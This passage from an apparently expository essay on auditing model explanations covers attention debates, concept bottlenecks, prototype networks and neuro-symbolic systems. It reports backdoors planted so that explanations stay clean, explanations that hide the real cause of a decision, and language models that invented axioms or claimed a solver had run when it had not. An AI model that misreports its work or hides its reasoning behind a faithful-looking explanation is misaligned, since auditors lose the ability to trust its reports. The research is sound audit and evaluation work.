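| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one. Only overlap singles out "pet". The score in the second column can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and the score in the third column is perfect for "pet", "dog" and "cat".

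The second column corresponds to a very common procedure, in which researchers show people the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and ask whether the label fits. They don't check the inputs that fit the label but leave the unit inactive, so labels that are too broad pass the test.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two checks on the scoring methods. They start with a correct label and either remove a random half of the inputs it covers or add random inputs until it covers twice as many. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only 5 of the 18 scores they examined passed, including overlap and ordinary correlation.

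Rare concepts cause most of the failures. If a variable is active on 10 of 10,000 applications, a label that covers those 10 and 10 others is 99.9 per cent accurate, but its overlap with the variable is only 0.5. Accuracy failed both checks, and it is the score that Oikarinen and colleagues list for *Concept Bottleneck Models*, the system that grades X-rays and identifies birds. A developer who reports 99 per cent concept accuracy should also report how often each concept occurs.

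These checks only cover what activates a unit. To test how the unit affects the output, an auditor has to change its value. A "high debt" variable could have an accurate label and still have no effect on the decision.

### The attention dispute

The best-known debate about whether an explanation matches the computation concerns attention, a mechanism whose weights researchers had treated as a built-in explanation. Each experiment in this debate could establish less than the papers' titles suggest.

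*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studies networks that read a text in both directions and produce a hidden state for each word. Attention gives the hidden states weights that add up to 1, and the network classifies the weighted sum. If the network classifies a film review as negative and "waste" has the largest weight, that does not by itself show that "waste" produced the verdict.

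Jain and Wallace first compared the attention weights with other measures of importance. On long film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation with the effect of leaving out one word at a time was about 0.30. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, both correlations were close to 0.1. With a simpler network that processes each word separately, the correlation with gradients rose to at least 0.65 on the same texts. This suggests that the correlations were lower in the main network because a word's hidden state, such as the one at "waste", can contain information from every other word in the review.

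Low correlation doesn't show which measure is wrong. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the alternatives to attention are not ground truth, and explanation methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. But in Jain and Wallace's experiments, gradients and leaving words out generally agreed with each other more than either did with attention, so attention is more likely to be the measure that is wrong.

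Next, Jain and Wallace kept the hidden states fixed and changed the attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction, even when one word had held most of the weight. For each text, they also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the output within 0.01 of its original value. The difference was often close to the largest possible. In one negative review, the emphasis moved from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed the same.

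The arithmetic makes this less mysterious. Write s₁, s₂ and so on for the evidence that each hidden state supplies, and a₁, a₂ and so on for the attention weights. The network's score is

a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + a₃s₃ + …

If reading in both directions has spread the evidence so that every s is close to 2, the score is also close to 2 whatever the attention weights are, because the weights add up to 1. The experiment therefore shows that a word can have a large weight without the prediction depending on that weight. But when a few words in a hospital record clearly indicated diabetes, moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

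Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but disputed the rest of their argument. They pointed out that a trained part of the network computes the attention weights, whereas Jain and Wallace had overwritten them by hand, separately for each text. Nobody had shown that a single model would produce the alternative weights by itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may provide one of several possible explanations.

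As a control, they first retrained the network with all attention weights forced to be equal. On the two news datasets, its score hardly changed (0.964 against 0.960 on one of them). Attention contributed almost nothing to performance there, so those datasets couldn't show whether it explains the network's predictions. They also trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting point. On the diabetes records, attention for patients without the diagnosis varied considerably between networks, which makes the alternative attention weights that Jain and Wallace found there seem less surprising.

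They then trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions while keeping their attention weights as different as possible. On film reviews, an imitator matched the original's accuracy with clearly different attention, although the differences were smaller than those Jain and Wallace had obtained by hand. The result supports Jain and Wallace's main point with better evidence than their own, because here a working model produces the rival explanation.

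Wiegreffe and Pinter got their strongest result for attention by passing the weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. On film reviews, this network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the original attention and 0.700 with the attention from an imitator. The pattern was similar on two other datasets, but on the fourth the imitator's weights did as well as the original's. So trained attention usually contains information about which words matter for the task. This doesn't show that attention is faithful, because a word can be useful for judging film reviews in general without having determined this model's answer.

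The two teams' positions are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter caution against treating attention as the one true account of a prediction, and Jain and Wallace allow that other kinds of attention may work better. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone would use attention to explain predictions when other methods were designed specifically to score input words. Those methods have not clearly proved better, however. In Basu and Chakraborty's deletion tests on short film reviews, attention beat gradients in all seven language models. Auditors therefore need to test the particular explanation in the particular system, because a general verdict on attention doesn't carry over to individual cases.

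### What a high score can miss

Removal tests score an explanation by what it includes, so an explanation can score well while omitting a small influence that matters. Suppose that deleting the debts from a loan application lowers the probability of rejection from 0.90 to 0.35, and deleting a sentence about the applicant's religion lowers it to 0.86. A highlight that covers only the debts scores 0.55, far better than random words would. But the omitted effect of 0.04 would be enough to reverse decisions near the borderline, and it is about the average effect of religion in the study of loan decisions by Arcuschin and colleagues. A lender could pass the test comfortably while breaking its own policy by using religion.

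These tests also don't provide a correct explanation to compare against. Researchers can get one by training a model to follow a known rule. They can also test whether a system's explanations help people or other models predict its outputs. Written reasoning needs further tests because a chain of thought contains claims about steps as well as about words.

Even a correct highlight doesn't show what the model did with the highlighted words. Basu and Chakraborty describe their own test as behavioural for this reason, because it relates words to outputs without examining the internal calculation. If the sentence "I owe 40,000 dollars" alone reproduces a rejection, the model may have weighed the amount, or it may reject anyone who mentions owing money. Either way, the highlight and the scores would be the same. An auditor could distinguish the two possibilities by changing 40,000 to 40 instead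 of deleting the sentence, but only if someone had thought of the second one.

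## What have tests found in classifiers built to explain themselves?

Highlighting a sentence in the input doesn't show how the model used it. Some designers try to solve this by building the explanation into the classifier, so that the network first computes a few readable quantities and then derives its answer from them. Most tests of these designs use handwritten digits or photographs of birds, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it goes wrong in a bank or a hospital.

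### Sums with adjustable weights

David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola arrived at their design, in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, by loosening an ordinary linear model. They replaced its inputs with concepts that one network extracts, and its fixed weights with relevance scores that another network computes afresh for each input:

f(x) = θ(x)·h(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

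Here hᵢ(x) is the degree to which concept i is present and θᵢ(x) is its relevance. If a concept for diagonal strokes has a value of 0.8 on a handwritten digit and a relevance of 5 for the answer "7", it adds 4 to the logit for "7". In the digit experiments, the network learns the concepts by itself, and users work out what each one stands for from the training images that activate it most.

The formula alone guarantees very little, because almost any function fits it. As long as h₁(x) is never zero, a developer can set θ₁(x) to f(x)/h₁(x) and every other relevance score to zero. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola acknowledge that without further constraints their model would be no more interpretable than any deep network. They therefore add a training penalty that makes the relevance scores change slowly, so that the model behaves like a linear one near each input.

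They want explanations to be explicit (a person can understand them), faithful (the relevance scores reflect true importance) and stable (similar inputs get similar explanations). For explicitness they offer examples for the reader to judge. To test faithfulness, they set a concept's relevance to zero and compare the drop in the predicted probability with the score. As with edits at the last layer of the Guide Labs model, algebra settles most of that test in advance. To test stability, they search near an input x for the altered input x′ that maximises

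‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

which is the change in the relevance scores per unit of change in the concepts. Their networks did much better on this measure than post-hoc methods, and the penalty cost little accuracy. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.11 per cent without it and 98.7 per cent at its strongest setting.

But the ratio only checks the relevance scores, which are half of the explanation. If a small change to the picture makes the concepts change a lot while the relevance scores stay the same, the denominator grows and the model looks more stable. Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, attacked the concepts. They altered a picture of a 9 until its concept values resembled those of a 2, yet the network still answered "9" and its relevance scores hardly changed. Across the test set, an altered picture's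 concept values were typically closer to those of some other digit than the concept values of two ordinary pictures of the same digit are to each other. The alterations could be fairly large, since each pixel could change by up to 0.3, nearly a third of the range if black is 0 and white is 1.

They also attacked an older network that compares a whole digit with 15 stored digits and combines the distances using fixed weights. Because the weights never change, this network has a perfect stability ratio of zero for every input. Before the attack, one 2 was at a distance of 0.23 from the nearest stored 2. After the attack, its nearest match was a stored 0, at a distance of 0.94, but the network still classified it as a 2.

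Zheng and colleagues suggest training on altered images or extending the stability requirement to the concepts. Their results are from 2019 and concern small networks, so they do not necessarily apply to every later additive design. The flaw in the ratio is arithmetic, however, so a developer who quotes such a figure today should be able to say whether it covers the concepts as well as their weights.

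### "This looks like that"

In the prototype network of Chen and colleagues, known as ProtoPNet, an ordinary image network divides a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and computes a hidden state for each cell. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes for each bird species, each of them a list of numbers as long as a hidden state. For every prototype, it finds the cell with the nearest hidden state and turns the distance d into a similarity score:

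similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant. A distance of zero gives the highest possible score, and a very large distance gives a score near zero. One photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. The last layer multiplies the scores by weights and adds them up to give a logit for each species.

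During training, the algorithm replaces each prototype with the hidden state of the nearest patch in a training photograph of the same species, so the developer can show the prototype as a picture. Chen and colleagues say that the resulting explanations are "actually used during classification", which is true of the similarity scores. But the user sees two pictures side by side and has to guess why the network scores them as similar.

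In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue that the pictures explain the decision only if the network and a person agree on which patches are similar. They found patches that the network rates as similar but a person would not, and patches that look similar to a person but that the network rates as different.

The researchers looked for patches that only the network treats as similar by adding noise, too faint for a person to see, to photographs that the network classified correctly. In one case, the network then matched a stored image of a bird's head to the stomach of the bird in the photograph, more strongly than it had matched the real head, and still named the right species. On 200 photographs, the noise moved at least one of the five strongest matches 99.5 per cent of the time in one network and 93 per cent in another. Training on noisy images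 cut those rates to 34 and 27 per cent, but accuracy on clean photographs fell from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent in the first network and from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent in the second.

In their other experiment, which needs no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues applied JPEG compression, which leaves traces that people barely notice, to the training photographs of a random half of the 200 bird species. This might happen by accident when data come from several sources. One of the resulting networks classified 80.19 per cent of test photographs correctly when they were compressed in the same pattern and 44.75 per cent when they were not. The network had clearly learned to use the traces, but its explanations showed parts of birds matched with similar-looking parts of birds and gave no sign that compression mattered. When the researchers compressed photographs of all species at random during training, the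 accuracy gap nearly vanished, although the similarity scores still shifted somewhat with compression.

Hoffmann and colleagues describe their paper as a call for caution and don't dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They point out that neural networks in general are known to be vulnerable to noise and compression. The compression result is more worrying for an auditor. If most of a hospital's scans of sick patients came from one machine, a network could learn to recognise the machine while its explanations highlighted tissue.

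Researchers have since tried to measure how reliably a prototype matches the same body part. Consistency is the extent to which it does so across different photographs of its species, and stability is the extent to which it still does so after small changes to the image. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) credits both measures to Huang and colleagues. *OPAL* (2026) reports that ProtoPNet scores 28.3 out of 100 for consistency and 56.7 for stability, while the paper's own newer design scores 50.5 and 75.9. These figures come from a single set of bird photographs, and *OPAL* warns against generalising from them. Both measures check only where a match lands, so a prototype could match the head every time and still be responding to image compression.

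Users also usually see only the strongest few matches. According to *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025), these don't fully justify the decision, because it also depends on weaker matches. With ten prototypes for each of 200 species, 2,000 similarity scores could contribute.

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) replaced the prototypes of newer bird classifiers with patches from photographs of cars. Accuracy fell from 87.2 to 85.7 per cent in the best network and from 84.5 to 77.8 per cent in the smallest. One network now recognised a seabird called the least auklet chiefly by the resemblance between its eye and a headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4. The similarity scores still determined the answer, as designed. But the network computes those scores from a list of numbers representing each picture, and a quite different picture can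 have nearly the same numbers.

An honest developer would have no reason to use car parts. But accuracy alone would not reveal the swap, and users who see only small patches may have trouble spotting it. Baniecki and Biecek worry that people look for a resemblance and find one. A user study called HIVE examined this bias.

The same researchers also planted a backdoor in prototype classifiers for skin lesions and bone X-rays. A backdoor is a hidden rule, in this case one that changes the answer when the image contains a small mark. In the version designed to stay hidden, the mark changed between 75 and 91 per cent of predictions, depending on the network and the type of image, while the explanations stayed close to the originals. In some cases, however, the explanation highlighted the mark. Looking through the prototypes in advance would not have exposed the backdoor, because none of the pictures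 that illustrate them contained the mark. Planting a backdoor requires control over the training, so the danger comes mainly from a dishonest or compromised supplier.

Even without a backdoor, the medical classifiers treated about 65 per cent of bird photographs as ordinary medical images, although their design was supposed to let them abstain on unfamiliar input.

### Concepts with decimals

Baniecki and Biecek argue that concept bottlenecks are safer, because people name the concepts in advance and nobody can swap them for pictures of cars, but they did not test this. Concept bottlenecks are also prone to leakage.

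A concept bottleneck has an encoder, which turns the input into concept scores, and a label predictor, which turns the scores into an answer. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes three ways to train the pair, all from *Concept Bottleneck Models*. In independent training, the encoder learns to reproduce human annotations of the concepts (zeros and ones), and the predictor learns from those same annotations. In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the predictor then learns from the encoder's scores. In joint training, both learn at once by minimising a weighted sum of the errors in the concepts and in the final answer.

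The choice matters because the encoder's scores are usually decimals. Take a group of loan applicants who all have high debts, half of whom mention their religion. Suppose the encoder gives "high debt" a score of 0.92 for those who mention religion and 0.90 for the rest. Rounded to the nearest whole number, every score is 1 and every score is right. Now suppose the predictor keeps the logit for "approve" at zero and computes

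logit for "reject" = 100 × ("high debt" score) − 91

Applicants who mention religion get a logit of 1 and a 73 per cent probability of rejection, while the others get a logit of −1 and a 27 per cent probability. The model's explanation for both results is "high debt". An auditor who edits the "high debt" score would find nothing odd either, because setting it to 1 makes rejection almost certain and setting it to 0 makes approval almost certain, as the name suggests.

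The predictor receives no decimals during independent training, so it can't learn this code. In sequential training, it can use any information the decimals contain. Joint training also rewards the encoder for putting useful information in the decimals, because that reduces errors in the final answer.

The early evidence dates from 2021. As Espinosa Zarlenga recounts, Margeloiu and colleagues used heat maps to show that an encoder can predict a concept accurately while relying on features that don't belong to that concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that continuous scores can let the predictor use information about other concepts or the answer.

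Current measures of leakage rely on mutual information, which is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Write C for a concept's true value, Ĉ for the model's representation of it and Y for the correct answer in the data. Task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

so that the representation reveals more about the answer than the concept itself does. Suppose the loan model learned from past decisions in which officers rejected exactly those applicants who mentioned religion. Within the group, the true value of "high debt" is always 1 and reveals nothing about the decision, while the score reveals it completely. The task leakage is one bit. Inter-concept leakage is the same comparison with another concept in place of the answer. If "mentions religion" were also on the list of concepts, the "high debt" score would leak one bit about that as well.

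Mutual information is harder to measure in real networks, many of which represent a concept as a long list of continuous numbers. In these networks, researchers can only estimate it, as Parisini and colleagues and Makonnen and colleagues did in 2025, or use indirect signs. An auditor can also round every concept score to 0 or 1 and run the predictor again. In the loan example, rounding would give everyone in the group the same logit of 9, removing the difference between the two kinds of applicant.

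### Is leakage always a fault?

Espinosa Zarlenga thinks researchers have been too quick to condemn leakage. He points out that lists of concepts are usually incomplete, because annotation is expensive and developers can't foresee every concept they will need. If nobody has annotated "scales", a model that uses only the listed concepts will struggle to recognise reptiles. A useful model must therefore get the missing information from somewhere else, and forbidding leakage makes it inaccurate.

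He defines "benign leakage" by two conditions. Sufficiency means that the unnamed part of the representation, R, preserves everything in the input X that helps to predict the answer and that the concepts leave out:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localisation means that an intervention on a concept overwrites the part of the representation that holds what the concept contributes to predicting the answer. To encourage both, he penalises the model during training for wrong answers it gives when all the concepts are set to their true values.

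His main comparison uses bird photographs with only 22 annotated concepts. The leaky model adds 500 unnamed variables to the 22 concepts and trains with the penalty. The non-leaky model has only the 22 concepts and uses independent training.

| | Leaky model | Non-leaky model |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Concept score (ROC-AUC) | 93.65% | 93.90% |

The concept score is the probability that the model rates a random picture with the concept above a random picture without it, so 50 per cent is chance. The leaky model was far more accurate and predicted the concepts almost equally well. It also improved more when the researcher supplied the true concept values.

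He then compared the five largest weights that each model used for each species. On average, the models shared 4.31 of the five. Two non-leaky models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45, while a leaky model trained without the penalty shared 2.01 with the non-leaky one. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the leaky model trained with the penalty should not count as interpretable if the non-leaky one does.

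The results refute the claim that leakage always prevents people from correcting a model through its concepts. They are weaker evidence that the two models reason alike. Comparing only the largest weights can miss most of a prediction, since five terms of 1.0 add up to 5 but 500 terms of 0.02 add up to 10. The leaky model must also have been right on at least 25.7 per cent of the photographs where the other was wrong. Much of that gain presumably came from information that none of the 22 names describes.

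Espinosa Zarlenga replies that even a non-leaky model can't fully explain its predictions when the list of concepts is incomplete, and that a partial explanation is still useful. Espinosa Zarlenga seems to confuse explaining a bird's species with explaining the model's answer. The 22 concepts can't fully explain which species a bird belongs to, but they can account for what the non-leaky model answered, including its mistakes.

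Leakage that is "benign" in the defined sense could also matter in an audit, because it could still break a lender's policy. If past loan officers discriminated by religion, religion helps to predict their decisions, so sufficiency requires the unnamed part of the model to encode it. Espinosa Zarlenga regards worries about such shortcuts as legitimate but sets them aside because they affect neural networks in general.

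His leaky model keeps its unnamed variables separate from the named ones, so a developer can report how much the unnamed ones contribute to each prediction, as Guide Labs does for its language model. That is an advantage over the "high debt" score, where the extra information carried in the decimals appears in the explanation as debt.

### Choosing words that give the answer away

The remaining design is a text classifier that selects a few words and predicts from those alone. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) proposed an early version. Because the selector reads the whole text, its choice of words can convey information that the words themselves do not contain.

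Suppose a selector passes one sentence of each loan application to a classifier. If the applicant mentions religion, the selector passes on the sentence about debts; otherwise, it passes on the sentence about the applicant's job. The classifier has learned to reject when it receives a sentence about debts and to approve when it receives one about a job. A rejected applicant is told that the decision rests on "I owe 40,000 dollars". That sentence gets a perfect sufficiency score, because it was the classifier's only input and feeding it in again reproduces the rejection, even though the mention of religion determined the outcome. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training rewards the two networks jointly for correct answers, whatever signaling code they develop between them.

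Limiting the number of words doesn't prevent the choice of words from encoding the decision. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 words from 100, enough to convey about 44 bits, and a decision between approval and rejection takes only one bit.

An auditor can easily catch a crude code by showing a person only the selected words. If the selector picked "the" for every rejection and "a" for every approval, the person could only guess the decision. This check would miss the code based on debts and jobs, because a person who read about a large debt might also reject somebody. To expose that code, an auditor has to change the words the selector left out. Deleting the sentence about religion would switch the highlight from debts to the job and turn the rejection into an approval.

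This argument proves only that the design permits such codes. How often ordinary training produces them is a question for experiments.

### A readable step after an unreadable one

In all four designs, an ordinary network produces the concept values, similarity scores or selected words, and a later step turns them into the answer. The architecture's guarantees cover the later step, but the ordinary network determines what the intermediate values mean. Training doesn't reliably make these values match their names, because any useful information in them reduces the error in the final answer, whether or not it fits the name.

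Some of these faults are more worrying than others. The researchers had to craft the inputs that turned a 9 into a 2 or a stomach into a head, so those failures matter most where someone gains from misleading an auditor. Compression traces and leaky concept scores can arise in ordinary training, so even a well-intentioned lender's model could have either.

Named concepts help an auditor look for such faults, because each name implies which changes to the input should not affect the variable. For "high debt", the auditor can add or remove the sentence about religion and check that the score stays the same. But the permitted error has to reflect the effect on the answer. In the loan example, a small shift from 0.90 to 0.92 raised the probability of rejection from 27 to 73 per cent.

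## Are systems that execute their stated steps auditable?

In a concept bottleneck, training shapes both the concepts and the weights that turn them into an answer. Some designers write that last step themselves, as a logical rule or arithmetic, and use a neural network only to supply the symbols it needs. Researchers call such systems neuro-symbolic. In a self-driving car, for example, a network could detect pedestrians and red lights in dashcam images, and a fixed rule would stop the car if the network detects either.

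The rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian" is faithful by construction, because the rule the user reads is the one that runs. This holds even when the network's outputs are uncertain. If the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" an independent probability of 0.2, the rule gives "stop" a probability of 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92, which anyone can recalculate.

The guarantee doesn't extend to the network. Developers often train it only on the final answers, so it learns whatever symbols make the rule produce the correct answer.

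### Two bits read backwards

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), gives the smallest example of what can go wrong. A system takes pictures of two handwritten digits, a and b, each 0 or 1, and has to output a XOR b, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. Suppose the network classifies every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0.

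| Digits in the picture | Digits the network reports | XOR of the reported digits | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Flipping both digits never changes whether they differ, so the system's final answer is always right even though every digit it reports is wrong. More training data can't help, because the table already covers every possible combination. This is a reasoning shortcut, a way of getting right answers from intermediate concepts that don't match their labels.

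The system meets the Guide Labs condition of agreement but not that of interpretation. An auditor who changes the variable called "first digit" can predict exactly how the answer will change, but the variable holds the opposite of the first digit.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, worked out how to count the possible shortcuts. Write g for the true symbols, α(g) for the symbols that the network reports, and β for the rule. A mapping α fits the training data if

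β(α(g)) = β(g)

for every combination g in the data. If the XOR network looks at both digits together, it can turn each of the four pairs into either of the two pairs with the same XOR. That gives 2⁴ = 16 mappings that fit, of which 15 are shortcuts. If it has to read each digit separately, only the correct reading and the reversed one remain. Replacing XOR with addition removes the reversed reading as well, since 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 have different sums.

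### How often training finds a shortcut

The count shows only what could happen, so Marconato and colleagues also trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system to test how often shortcuts occur in practice. For each kind, they collected 30 runs that fitted the data almost perfectly. On a three-bit version of XOR, every run had learned a shortcut, even though the training data contained every combination. On the sum of two handwritten digits, between 83 and 100 per cent of runs had learned one. When the researchers made the systems process each symbol separately, the shortcuts disappeared from both tasks.

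Incomplete training data can also lead a system to get sums right while misidentifying the digits. In another addition task, the systems saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, always two even digits or two odd ones. The researchers scored sums and digits separately with F1, which combines the share of a system's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. One system scored 99.3 out of 100 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits.

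Real dashcam pictures gave a less extreme result. The system used 21 concepts to choose which actions were safe, and scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. Pedestrians and red lights are easy to confuse because the car should stop for both. A car that confuses them can stop at the right moments while reporting "red light" as the reason it stopped for a pedestrian. If somebody reuses the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance may not stop for people in the road. A mathematical proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would not prevent this, because it would apply only to whatever the network classifies as a pedestrian.

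*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of test into a public benchmark called rsbench. Its tasks include arithmetic on handwritten digits, logic puzzles with coloured shapes, and real and computer-generated driving scenes. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on two of these tasks.

| System | Shape puzzle: answers | Shape puzzle: concepts | Generated driving scenes: actions | Generated driving scenes: concepts |
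|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog (fixed rule) | 87 | 25 | 80 | 49 |
| Logic Tensor Networks (fixed rule) | 77 | 35 | 82 | 46 |
| Concept bottleneck, given some concept labels | 36 | 59 | 60 | 61 |
| Ordinary network | 72 | 33 | 93 | 44 |
| CLIP (pretrained image model) | 99 | 32 | 90 | 43 |

The last two systems have no named concepts, so the researchers extracted them afterwards, and this extraction can add errors. Even so, the systems with a fixed rule had no clear advantage in concept quality. When the researchers changed the driving rule to allow for emergencies, DeepProbLog's score on the actions fell from 80 to 62, and Logic Tensor Networks' score fell from 82 to 72.

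The suite also measures concept collapse, which is 1 − p/m, where m is the number of possible concept values and p is the number the network uses. A network that labels every digit as 4 has high collapse, but the reversed XOR network has none because it uses both values. An auditor needs a table comparing true values with reported ones to catch the reversal.

### Preventing shortcuts, or at least noticing them

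The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. On the dashcam pictures, this raised the concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 and lowered the action score from 71.4 to 68.2. The remedy failed for the concepts behind left turns, where the labels were poor. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of concepts.

Another remedy is to train the same network on a second task. In an experiment with only three pairs of digits, systems that learned addition alone scored zero on the digits, while those that learned both addition and multiplication scored at least 98. The second task helps because few wrong readings give both the right sum and the right product. However, a developer may not have a suitable second task.

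Developers can also require the network to redraw the picture from its symbols. This discourages it from giving two different digits the same symbol, but a network that consistently swaps two symbols can still redraw both digits. In the task with even and odd pairs, no single remedy worked reliably. Combining remedies raised the digit score above 96 for two of the systems, but the third never exceeded 61.5.

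Some checks don't need concept labels. A tool in rsbench counts the mappings that fit a task before anyone trains a model, and a count above 1 means a shortcut exists. With complete data on three bits, it finds 6 mappings for AND and 24 for XOR. With only one training example, the count for XOR rises to 192. The tool assumes the network handles concepts separately, so a low count is less reassuring for a network that doesn't.

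A developer can also train several networks and compare the symbols they output. If one XOR network labels a digit 0 and another labels the same digit 1, at least one has learned a shortcut. Agreement doesn't prove that they avoided shortcuts, since all of them may have learned the same one.

A single network that expressed its doubt would be simpler, but training can discourage this. Suppose a network gives each XOR digit an independent 50 per cent chance of being 1. The XOR rule then gives the right answer a probability of only 50 per cent, while a confident network gets it right every time, whether it reads the digits correctly or consistently swaps 0 and 1.

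### Modules that do each other's jobs

Neural module networks also execute a visible program, but its steps are themselves small neural networks. The sentence "All the dogs are black" becomes

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

The program fixes the order of the steps, while training determines what each module does. If "find[dogs]" returns only the black dogs, the count of black dogs is still correct, even though "filter[black]" removed nothing.

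In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) tested whether each module performs the operation it is named for. They gave the system correct programs for sentences about pairs of photographs, then compared the objects each module selected with those that experts had marked as correct in 536 examples. The highest possible F1 score was 0.89, because the system could choose only from boxes that another program had drawn around objects.

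The version with the most flexible counting module classified 71.2 per cent of sentences correctly but had a module score of 0.11. Its counter received the objects' visual features, so it could learn to do the work of "find" and "filter" itself. Replacing it with a counter that simply added up the probabilities it received raised the module score to 0.28, with 68.4 per cent accuracy. The version with the highest module score reached 0.47, with 68.7 per cent accuracy. It used another restricted counter, trained "find" and "filter" on labelled objects first, and hid from each module the words it wasn't supposed to use.

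Subramanian and colleagues call their measure faithfulness, but it compares a module's output with what a person expects. The score therefore falls just as much when a module does its own task badly as when it does another module's task. The "find" module scored 0.71 on dogs and 0.05 on safety pins, perhaps only because safety pins are small and rare. To tell the two faults apart, an auditor could recolour a dog in the photograph and check whether "find[dogs]" still selects it.

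Better modules don't always make a system more capable. On photographs, versions with higher module scores handled new kinds of program no better than those with lower scores. But on questions about written passages, training the modules directly helped. A system trained on "maximum" and "greater than" scored 78.3 on "minimum" and "less than" when its modules were trained directly, and 32.3 when they weren't.

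### Programs written by language models

A language model can write a new program for each question. In *Logic-LM* (2023), the model translates a logic problem into formal statements, and a solver works out the answer by applying fixed rules of inference. Faithful Chain-of-Thought, which Lyu and colleagues introduced the same year, also has the model translate the question and a solver run the translation. Nothing executes ordinary written reasoning, so the answer does not have to follow from it.

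*Logic-LM* claims faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct", and most of the difficulty lies in that condition. Some translations into formal logic are easy to check. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) prints each formal line next to its English sentence, so a reader can see that "Every dumpus is not red" became the rule that if something is a dumpus, it is not red. (The nonsense words keep the model from relying on general knowledge.) If the model had reversed the rule, the solver would still have run it.

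Some claims for these systems overlook the risk that the code misrepresents the problem. *SymbolLKG* (2026) describes its output as a rigorous formal proof or a logically valid assignment, with a level of interpretability that written reasoning alone can't reach. But a language model writes the solver code, and the system returns any error messages to the model until the code runs. This loop can repair a program that crashes, but a program that runs and misrepresents the problem produces no error message.

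*Draft-and-Prune* (2026) measures the two kinds of failure separately, reporting how many programs run and how many of those give the right answer. The second figure can still miss mistranslations, because a wrong program can give a right answer, as the XOR network does. The survey by Marconato and colleagues describes a 2025 study by Stein and colleagues in which language models invented poorly grounded symbols for their programs and still achieved high accuracy.

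Separating translation from proof doesn't prevent the problem either. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 made up axioms during the proof stage, which comparing the two stages could expose. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated the premises at the start, and a language model used as a judge could not detect the errors. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may make different mistakes.

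*Know Your Limits* (2026) found invented premises in legal reasoning too. A more basic failure was that some models reported that the solver had found an entailment or a contradiction when they hadn't run the code, and running it gave "neutral". In other cases, the solver reached the correct conclusion while the language model, reasoning without it, overlooked a constraint. Running the solver was therefore valuable, but an auditor would need the solver's own log to know that it had run.

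Even a correct log doesn't show why the model wrote the program it did. Suppose a lender's model writes a new rule for each application. For one applicant it writes "reject if debt payments exceed 40 per cent of income", and for another "reject if they exceed 45 per cent". Both applicants spend 42 per cent of their income on debt payments, so the first program rejects and the second approves, and rerunning the programs confirms both decisions. If the model sets the stricter limit whenever an applicant mentions religion, neither program will show it. The lender could prevent this by using one fixed program for everybody and letting the model extract only the figures.

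### A test of the case for execution

The best argument for these designs is that they leave an auditor less to check. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) points out that once the program is correct, the solver carries out the remaining steps deterministically. An auditor who disagrees with a symbol can correct it, rerun the program and see whether the decision changes.

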